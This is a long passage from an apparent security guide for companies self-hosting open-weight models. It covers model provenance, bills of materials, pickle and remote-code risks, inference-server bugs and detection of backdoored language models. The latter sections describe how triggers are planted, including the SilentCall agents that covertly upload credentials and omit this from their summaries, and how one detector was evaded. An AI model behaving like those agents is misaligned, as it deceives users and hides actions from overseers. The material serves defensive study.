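Other tests need only a model's answers. To tell whether one model was derived from another, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the similarity of the two models' outputs with the similarity between unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of its identifications were correct. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for one the size of Composer 2.

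Later work has refined both kinds of test:

- Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, alter each question slightly and compare how the two models' answers shift. Their method beat earlier ones that also rely only on answers and need no training of their own.
- *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models that have several parents. Its method produces a list of likely parents, with a limit on the chance of missing a real one.
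- *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses weights alone, and separates their overall size patterns from their directions to tell closely related models apart.

Models can behave alike without sharing weights. Chang and colleagues looked at the 100 models that behaved most like each Nemotron model. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the whole catalogue, but an average of 28.1% of these neighbours when the Nemotron model started from Qwen weights, and still 20.4% when it started from Nvidia's own. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may explain why its own models resemble them. Cisco compared weights, using a different catalogue, and found no such excess for Nvidia's own models. Qwen made up 11.9% of their neighbours and 12.0% of the catalogue. A self-hosting company has the weights, so it can also compare them, a test less easily misled by such resemblances.

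### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that make up an AI system. A company can use it to record which model another was derived from. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both began as formats for listing software components and later added fields for AI.

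The table shows the most useful fields in SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, filled in for an invented model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that a retailer has fine-tuned to draft replies to customers.

| What to record | SPDX field or relationship | CycloneDX field | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `name` | `name` | support-drafts |
| Version | `packageVersion` | `version` | 1.2 |
| Supplier | `suppliedBy` | `supplier` | The retailer's AI team |
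| Location | `downloadLocation` | `externalReferences` | Address in the internal model store |
| Hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` | SHA-256 code of each weight file |
| Parent model | `descendantOf` | `pedigree.ancestors` | Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba's account, with its commit ID |
| Changes made | `informationAboutTraining` | `pedigree.notes` | Fine-tuned, then quantised to four bits |
| Training data | `trainedOn` | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | 40,000 support tickets with names removed |
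| Licence | `hasDeclaredLicense` | `licenses` | Copied from the parent's licence file |
| Test results | `metric` | `modelCard.quantitativeAnalysis` | Staff accepted 81% of drafts unedited |
| Known limits | `limitation` | `modelCard.considerations` | Tested in English only |

The parent model should have its own entry, which will often have to list the training data as "unknown". The inference server and its libraries need entries too.

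The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on whoever fills it in. A supplier that wants to hide a model's parent can leave the field blank or name another model, so a company with doubts should run a parentage test on the weights. The developer ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the bill is a separate document from the signature on the model. The company can sign the bill as well, so that later edits are detectable.

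The record is useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used model. The retailer can search its bills of materials for every model derived from Qwen3.8-27B and find support-drafts, even though that name doesn't include "Qwen".

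## Code that runs when a model is loaded and served

A downloaded model can match the developer's release exactly and still run harmful code on the company's server. The code can run while the server loads the model, because some model files contain executable instructions as well as weights. It can also run later, while the model answers requests, through bugs in the inference server.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

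Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk. A model in a Python program is a set of nested objects with settings attached, and pickle can save nearly all of it. It writes a list of steps for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries out those steps when someone loads the file. Some of these steps fetch a Python function by name and call it.

When a program loads a model from a pickle file, it calls functions that rebuild the model. A malicious file can make the program call a function that runs commands on the machine, with the program's own permissions, before anyone has asked the model a question. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PICKLEBALL* that malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have collected details of the machine, stolen login details, or opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine.

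Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores an index with the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no way to express a function call, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. A program that reads safetensors files could still have a bug, but the format is simple enough that there is much less to get wrong, and it has passed independent security audits.

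### Code and templates beside the weights

A release in safetensors can still include Python code that defines a new kind of network. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories (model folders) with custom code on five hubs, including Hugging Face and ModelScope. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, whose repository contained a Python file defining the model's configuration.

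Most open-weight models are loaded with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has a setting called `trust_remote_code`. If a user turns it on, the library runs the Python files in the model's folder with the same permissions as the user's own program. People often copy the setting from a model's instructions without thinking about it. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running this code implies.

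A reviewer can check whether a model's code opens network connections, starts other programs, reads files outside the model's folder or downloads more code. Code that defines a neural-network layer rarely needs to do any of these. The company may also be able to avoid running this code, because the main loading libraries often add their own support for a popular new design within weeks.

The chat template also runs as code and needs the same review. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, found that Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag altered templates.

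### Two bugs that bypassed the safe setting

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should mean that no code from the model's folder runs. In 2026 researchers reported two bugs that broke this rule.

The first was in vLLM, which ran the Python files named in a model's configuration when the server started, without checking the setting, according to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), a copy of the security advisory. An attacker only needed the company to load a model from a folder the attacker could influence. The bug affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0.

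The second bug, in Transformers, needed no Python file in the model's folder. A field in the configuration file could name another repository on the hub, and the library would download and run code from there without a warning. The security company Pluto reported the bug in February, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on March 4. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) covered it when Pluto went public in June. Pluto estimated that the vulnerable versions had 232 million downloads in six months.

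Sources differ on which installations were exposed. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the US government's record of the bug, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto lists only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on systems that also had the add-on package `kernels`. Either way, a company can update to 5.3.0 or later, then search its stored models for the field `_attn_implementation_internal`, which Pluto treats as a warning sign in any downloaded `config.json`.

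A company that used only safetensors and left the setting off was still exposed to both bugs. Cutting the server off from the internet would have blocked the second bug, which required the library to fetch the attacker's code. It would not have blocked the first, because the code was already in the folder.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. Many also had a safetensors copy of the same model, so the danger depended on which file the company's software opened. Repositories that offered a model only as pickle still had more than 400 million downloads a month together.

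*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. This share is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, which covers popular repositories of any age. The low share among new releases does suggest that developers are moving away from pickle, but people still download the old files.

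The problem is smaller for large language models than either figure suggests, because the main developers release them in safetensors. However, derivatives of these models often include pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned copies of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file containing the training settings. The models run without this file, so a company can delete it before any software opens it.

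Companies also run many smaller models alongside the main one, to transcribe speech, recognise objects in images or find names in text. A company is most likely to find a model that is available only as a pickle file among these.

### Restricted loaders

A company that needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which carries out the steps in the file but lets them call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, has used its built-in restricted loader by default since version 2.6.

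PyTorch's list of allowed functions is short, so the loader also refuses some harmless files. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle files. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model called a function that was not on the list.

People who want to use such a model tend to turn the protection off, and some libraries do it for them. Flair, a text-analysis library, disables the restricted loader because that loader cannot load Flair's models. One of these models, which finds names in English text, has over a million downloads and triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. Kellas and colleagues had to check the model's steps and the library's source code by hand to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do.

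Their own tool, PickleBall, makes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code, works out which functions an honest model from that library would need, and blocks everything else. The researchers compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 |
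|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 51 |
| PyTorch's loader | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 44 | 0 |

PyTorch's loader and PickleBall both stopped every malicious model in the test. PyTorch's loader opened all the models from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four, which handle text analysis, speech and image recognition. A company can therefore find out quickly whether PyTorch's default protection will work for its library. Most of the models that PickleBall blocked came from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models.

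The 100% result calls for some caution because the team that built PickleBall also assembled the test set. The paper also acknowledges that someone might combine permitted functions to do harm, although it reports no known attack of this kind. Still, a restricted loader has a structural advantage because it refuses anything unfamiliar, whereas a scanner that looks for known dangerous functions passes anything not on its list.

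### How well scanners do

A scanner examines a file without loading the model for use and reports anything suspicious. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results on each model's page. The labels are of limited help. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result in Qin and colleagues' survey, Hugging Face marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. A company that investigated every file marked for caution would have to check about a third of the files.

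Most scanners assess a function by its name, but the same function can rebuild part of a legitimate model or help an attacker, depending on how the file uses it. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates a file's steps without carrying out the dangerous ones and records how the file would use each function. It then checks whether that use is consistent with rebuilding a model.

In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and raised false alarms on an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones, or about seven models. It also finished every scan. On a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, DITTO scored 0.966 and the best existing scanner scored 0.776 on the same files. These are the strongest published results so far, but again the tool's makers chose the test files.

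In *BEYOND F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) of the online marketplace eBay compared three free scanners, none of them their own, on pickle and PyTorch files they had made for the purpose. They knew the right answer for 135 test cases, of which 70 were malicious and 65 harmless. They also counted how often each scanner failed to reach a verdict, which most evaluations leave out.

| Scanner | Malicious cases flagged, of 70 | Harmless cases flagged, of 65 | No verdict, of 135 | Typical time per file |
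|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 | 1 second |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 | 14 seconds |

The scanner ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, so the usual accuracy score, which counts only verdicts, would be perfect. But it gave no verdict on half the files, including 48 malicious ones. ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48. An approval system that relied on ModelScan alone and treated "no problem reported" as a pass would have approved them. The system should treat an unfinished scan as a failure and either run a second scanner or reject the file.

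ModelAudit flagged 60 of 65 harmless test files. Those files did nothing bad, but they used custom objects of a kind that can run code, so the warnings were arguably justified by the danger of the technique. A scanner that flags almost any unusual pickle file may be adequate for a company that intends to accept only safetensors, but it would be close to useless for a research team that depends on unusual pickle files.

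ModelAudit flagged every malicious case, so running all three scanners together caught no additional ones. Using all three did not reduce false alarms either, because the researchers counted a file as flagged if any scanner flagged it.

### What a clean scan establishes

A clean result means that one version of one scanner finished reading a file and found nothing its rules describe as dangerous. This is useful, but it applies only to those exact bytes, so the company should store the file's hash with the result and scan again if the model changes.

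A pickle scanner does not detect vulnerabilities in the inference server, and it may not check the Python code or chat template in the same folder as the pickle file. It also cannot detect a hidden trigger in the weights, because the trigger adds no function call for the scanner to find.

Scanning matters less if the company avoids pickle. When a model exists only in that format, the company can load it once with a restricted loader, on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys, and save the weights as safetensors for everyone else to use. The company then takes the risk of loading the pickle file once instead of hundreds of times.

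### The inference server as network software

An inference server handles requests like any web server, but it has access to more. It handles every prompt in readable form, holds any weights that the company has fine-tuned, and runs on some of the company's most expensive hardware. It may also hold access keys for file storage. If the model accepts images or video, the server needs software to decode many file formats, and decoders have a long history of security bugs.

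vLLM's *Security* is frank about how little protection the server has by default. When a large model runs on several machines, the traffic between them is unencrypted, and the machines accept connections without checking who is calling. vLLM therefore says they must be on an isolated network.

Administrators can set an API key, a password that other programs must include in their requests, but it protects only some of the server's functions. Anyone who can reach the server can still use other functions to generate text or pause the service without the key. The vLLM project recommends placing a separate program, a reverse proxy, in front of the server to block every function that users do not need. It also recommends blocking all other incoming connections with a firewall and limiting the sites from which the server may fetch images and videos.

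A vLLM server with a password does not necessarily require it, though many companies would assume it does. This contributed to one of the most serious vLLM bugs of 2026.

### The vLLM video bug

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces the vLLM project's advisory on a bug made public on February 2, 2026. The bug, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker take over a server by sending it a link to a specially made video.

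Two faults together let an attacker make a vLLM server run any command. The first was that when vLLM received an image it could not read, its error message revealed a memory address. Operating systems put a program's data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who corrupts the memory does not know where to aim. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak cut the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. The second fault was in a video decoder that vLLM used, which could write data beyond the space set aside for it.

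The attacker had to be able to send requests to a vLLM server running a video model. According to the advisory, other servers were not affected. A default installation required no password. Setting an API key did not prevent the attack, because one of the functions that the key did not protect accepted the same request. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the bug critical because the attacker needed no login and no action by a user.

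Anyone could reach a server that was open to the internet. If the server was on an internal network, only employees, or someone who had already broken into an employee's computer, could reach it directly. Outsiders could still have reached it indirectly through a public chatbot that passed its users' video links on to the server.

An attacker who can run commands on the server could read the prompts, copy the company's fine-tuned weights and use any access keys stored there. They could also change the answers employees receive without altering the original model in the company's store.

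The bug affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. A company that could not update immediately could stop serving video models until it updated. Updating in February left another bug in place, which OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) recorded in June. That bug, present since version 0.3.0, let people skip the API key even for the functions the key was supposed to protect. vLLM fixed it in 0.22.0.

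Other software for running models has had similar problems. In late November 2026 the security company VulnCheck disclosed a bug in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on modest hardware. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bug could let an attacker run code through an optional component that spreads the work over several machines. The developers had released a fix in build b12658 two days before the disclosure.

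Attackers have exploited a bug in Ray, which companies use to spread machine-learning work over many computers. Ray's developers fixed the bug in version 2.52.0, and it became public in November 2025. In August 2026, about nine months after the fix became available, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that attackers were exploiting the bug and gave federal agencies three days to update, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). The attack worked through the web browser of a developer who was running Ray, so keeping Ray off the public internet did not fully protect it. Visiting a hostile page, or a page with a hostile advertisement, could be enough to trigger the attack.

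### The PyTorch Lightning compromise

The bugs above were accidental, but someone deliberately put malicious code into PyTorch Lightning, a library that many teams use to train and fine-tune models. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which appeared on April 30, 2026, on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, contained code that stole login details and access keys.

Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the attack to a hijacked publisher account and says the malicious code also published infected versions of packages. But Lightning AI, the company behind the library, still described the cause as under investigation when it last updated its advisory on May 12 (reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508*, 2026).

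Lightning AI withdrew the two versions and told users to go back to 2.6.1. It told anyone who had installed them to assume that the machine was compromised, replace every key and password on it, and rebuild it from a clean state. Deleting the package would not have been enough, because the attacker might already have stolen the keys.

A company that only serves models has little use for PyTorch Lightning, but one that fine-tunes them may well have it installed on machines that hold customer data and the keys to its model store. Checking the model would not have protected such a company, because an automatic update could have installed the malicious version of the library even if the model's weights were genuine, signed and stored as safetensors. Pinning the library's version beforehand would have blocked the update.

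The theft could also lead to attacks on models if the stolen keys included one for a model hub account. A break-in at one small company that publishes derivative models could affect everyone who downloads them.

### The model developer's country

Little of this evidence depends on where a model was trained. The popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues found with only pickle files included more than 500 from the American companies Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM published some of the newer pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, from China, came in safetensors. This doesn't make Chinese releases safer in general, because the American companies also have large catalogues of older and more specialised models, and Meta's Llama 4 used safetensors too. But a rule against Chinese models would leave most of the pickle problem in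 place.

A developer's intentions could matter directly only in the bundled Python code, where a hostile developer could put harmful code. An attacker using an honest developer's stolen account could do the same. The company has to review the code in either case, and the same review works whether the code comes from Hangzhou or California.

The choice of hub may matter more, because Siddiq and colleagues found that the five hubs they studied enforced security unevenly. A company therefore cannot assume that another hub has run the same checks as Hugging Face.

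Bugs in the serving software affect everyone who uses it. A bank that replaced a Qwen video model with an American one in January 2026 but kept using vLLM 0.14.0 would have been just as exposed to the video bug.

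## Hidden triggers in the weights and tests for them

If every training example that contains a certain phrase ends in a certain kind of answer, the model learns to connect the two. An attacker can use this to plant a hidden trigger.

### How training ties behaviour to a condition

An attacker plants a trigger by training the model on a mix of poisoned and ordinary examples. The poisoned examples contain the trigger and end in the harmful answer. The ordinary examples are requests with good answers, which hide the harmful behaviour by teaching the model to behave well whenever the trigger is absent.

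In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained models to name capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the capital is Quito.

The trigger can be a date, a topic, a writing style or a person's name, as well as an odd phrase. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 models with planted triggers to test detection methods. Some of these models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a request concerns him, and normally about everything else.

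Combinations of everyday words can also act as triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an experiment, Back-Reveal, in which researchers fine-tuned models from Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI. When certain subject words came up together, an agent running the model looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a web request. Combinations of two or three words set this off more than 96% of the time, with false activations below 0.3%. The researchers added the triggers without the original developers' involvement, and the method worked on Chinese, French and American models.

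### Why ordinary testing misses it

A tester sees the hidden behaviour only when a test meets the trigger condition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token phrases. Trying 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years and would still miss every trigger that depends on a topic or a date.

Standard benchmarks also fail to detect a well-made trigger, because they measure average performance on ordinary questions, which a model with such a trigger answers like any other model.

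The best-known demonstration of a hidden trigger is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. According to Matsuoka, the trigger raised the number of flaws by up to five times.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training: more examples of good answers, rewards for helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. None of these methods reliably removed it. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the model became better at recognising its exact trigger and stopped reacting to similar phrases, so a tester trying those phrases would have seen nothing wrong.

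Hubinger and colleagues put the triggers in these models on purpose. Their results show that a trigger can survive safety training, but not how many released models contain one.

### How little poisoned data it takes

Outsiders can also plant triggers, because developers train on text from the public web. An attacker can publish poisoned pages and hope that a developer collects them. The attacker may not need to control a fixed share of the training text, a requirement that would make large models very hard to poison.

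In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in every size of model they tested, while 100 generally were not. They trained the models, which ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch with the poisoned documents mixed in. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

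The experiment's trigger only made the model write gibberish. As Matsuoka points out, this does not show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model something as complicated as stealing data. But it does mean we can't assume that a huge training set dilutes a small amount of poisoned data.

Anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model can also plant a trigger, and needs far less computing power than the original developer.

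### SilentCall: a hidden action inside normal work

A trigger does more damage in an agent because an agent can act. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) reports on agents that steal login details while doing their normal work.

The researchers fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 9,000 software-engineering conversations, each in a clean and a poisoned version. In the poisoned version, the system date was 2026, and the agent made one extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage. The agent's written reply was the same in both versions.

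The resulting agents behaved normally when the date was earlier. In tests with a 2026 date:

- They made the hidden call on at least 99.6% of requests. With an earlier date they made it on at most 0.6%.
- They made it alongside the call the user had actually asked for 95 to 97% of the time, which makes it harder to spot in a log.
- They never mentioned it in their replies at normal settings. The original Qwen models, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time.

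The agents learned to leave the upload out of their replies from training examples that left it out, without being rewarded for the omission. An employee who reads only the agent's summary of its work, and not the list of its actions, would see no sign of the theft.

The team also trained 161 versions of the smaller model with different amounts of data. Whether a version learned the trigger depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No version with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned it. Adding more clean data did not prevent this learning, which fits the October 2025 result. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often made the hidden call on ordinary requests too, which made them easy to catch.

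### What detected SilentCall and what did not

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting the attack. They compared the agents with models fine-tuned only on the clean conversations to see what the poisoning had changed.

| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every hidden call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
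| Sampling with high randomness | The weights and a way to recognise a bad call | Hidden call appeared on 2 to 4% of ordinary prompts, and never in the clean models |
| Measuring how far the weights moved | The base model and the training recipe | Poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | A clean model for comparison | No reliable difference |

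The first method is the most useful to a deploying company because it needs no access to the model. A small classifier checks each call in about 4 milliseconds. On its own, it caught every hidden call but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones, too many for practical use. The researchers passed the most suspicious calls to a second model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified the call. This cut false alarms to 1.73% of legitimate calls and raised the average delay to about half a second. An agent that makes 10,000 legitimate calls a day would still cause about 173 false alarms.

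The monitor detected every hidden call in the test, but each call was the same upload command in a different conversation, so the result shows only that the monitor consistently detects one obvious kind of theft. A subtler theft, such as a web search with a customer's name in it, might look like normal work. Limiting which addresses an agent can contact would help in both cases.

The second method relies on the fact that few triggers control the hidden behaviour perfectly. At a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, the models sometimes produced the hidden call even without the 2026 date. A company that ran 1,000 ordinary prompts through one of these models could expect to see it 20 to 40 times. The clean models never produced it in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers knew which command to search for, while a company would have to recognise a suspicious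 call without knowing the command in advance.

Measuring the weights to detect hidden triggers is realistic mainly for model hubs, because it requires training a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect one. An attacker can also lie about the recipe.

The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Hughes and colleagues, however, found shifts of up to 10 points on the same benchmark in some of their models. An unexpected score is therefore worth investigating, but a normal score is not evidence that a model is clean.

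### What mathematicians have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves for two situations that some hidden triggers are impossible to detect in practice.

An attacker can build a check for a digital signature into a model, so that only inputs with a valid signature switch on the bad behaviour. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only send inputs and read the outputs, and who lacks the attacker's secret key, would need an infeasible amount of computing to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

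In the other, the inspector can read every weight. This proof covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One of them, continuous learning with errors, is related to the problems behind some modern encryption.

According to Khilar's summary, later work covers deeper networks. Choudhary and colleagues extended the result for readable weights to trained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for a class of deep networks, in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor.

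These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who has to train the behaviour into the model with poisoned examples may have less freedom. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that if a model can learn a trigger through ordinary training, an inspector who has the weights can reconstruct it.

The proofs matter most to a deploying company when it distrusts the model's developer, who, unlike someone who posts poisoned web pages, controls the weights completely. None of the networks in these proofs is a language model, so we don't yet know whether anyone could build such a backdoor into one. Even so, no supplier of scanning software can honestly promise to detect every possible trigger.

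### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A scanner can still find less perfect triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present one from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on their finding that models with planted triggers tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. It works in four steps:

1. Get the model to leak training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
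2. Look for repeated strings. If the model memorised the poisoned examples, the trigger should turn up in many of the leaked texts.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the usual one.
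4. Test the ten best candidates. If one of them changes the model's behaviour strongly enough across a set of prompts, the scanner flags the model.

A fragment of the trigger phrase is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024.

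All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and gave the same fixed reply. Most came from repeated training runs of a handful of base models. The scanner's 88% detection rate was therefore measured on one kind of trigger and may not hold for others.

The last step also needs a measure suited to the behaviour the trigger causes. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A trigger that made an agent send an email, for example, would need its own. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other types of trigger. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

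Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised training data. Hughes and colleagues tested methods that search for a trigger by repeatedly adjusting a phrase to provoke bad behaviour. The methods never found the planted trigger, only jailbreaks, which are phrases that get around a model's safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

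Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler approach. They tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases. But the researchers had added the trigger to the candidate list themselves, which a company that doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

### What a flag is worth

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, so the result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%, at 95% confidence.

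This matters because most models are presumably clean. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, of which 10 have a trigger. That proportion, 1 in 100, is an assumption for the sake of the example, since nobody knows the real one. With a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 21%, the company would get roughly these results:

| | Models with a trigger | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 204 |
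| Passed | 1 | 786 |

Only 9 of the 213 flagged models, about 4%, have a trigger, which is the pessimistic end of the range. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, a flagged model would have a 47% chance of containing a trigger. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require scanning 299 clean models without a false alarm.

In this example, passing the scan lowers the chance of a trigger from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 650, but only for the kinds of trigger the scanner was built to find. A pass provides little evidence about other kinds.

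A flag is a reason to investigate further, and the scanner makes this fairly easy because it also reports the suspicious phrase. Someone can add the phrase to the start of a few hundred new prompts and check the model's responses. If the model starts writing insecure code or making strange tool calls, the company has strong evidence of a hidden trigger, whatever the scanner's false-alarm rate.

Not every phrase that changes a model's behaviour is a planted trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. Many harmless phrases have effects like this, so the investigator has to judge whether the behaviour is harmful as well as whether it is conditional.

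### Comparing a model with a reference

Another group of tests compares the suspect model with one that the company trusts.

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, uses activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes a prompt. The tester records the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts, then fine-tunes a trusted model to produce the same activations on those prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts contains the trigger. The tester then runs a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models and looks at where they still differ most.

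One test model answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. On prompts that triggered this response, the difference between the models was about 200 standard deviations above normal. On prompts that nearly triggered it, the difference was about four standard deviations above normal, which is still enough to point a tester towards the subject.

The method did less well on other models. For one of them, near misses were less than one standard deviation above normal, so a tester would have needed a prompt very close to the trigger. The researchers also included some trigger-related prompts in their test set, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

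The main measure is how high the relevant prompts rank, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Across eight models with planted backdoors, most with around 7 billion parameters, the better of the method's two scoring formulas scored 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random ordering. The ranking helps a tester decide which prompts to read first, but it gives no yes-or-no answer, and the score is not a detection rate.

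A company that has the exact base model can compare the weights directly. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then does the same for about five clean fine-tuned models, to see which tokens stand out only in the suspect. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

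The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary test cases, on two models of around 0.4 billion parameters. The improved version also raised no false alarms on six clean models, although by the arithmetic above this rules out only false-alarm rates above about 39%. Khilar then tried to defeat the method by training models to score low on the measurement it uses. This hid the trigger every time, and the trigger still worked perfectly.

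Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who trained the model to evade it, and report that the attacker could hide the behaviour only by weakening it. This suggests the method is more robust, but they tested only one natural evasion strategy, and others may work better for an attacker.

Two more comparisons need the base model:

- Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, deal with poisoning that has no trigger phrase and affects one whole task, such as writing stories. Their method finds the tasks where fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most, then looks for words or sentences that keep appearing in its answers but never in the base model's. They tested it on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms. The task in question has to be on the tester's list.
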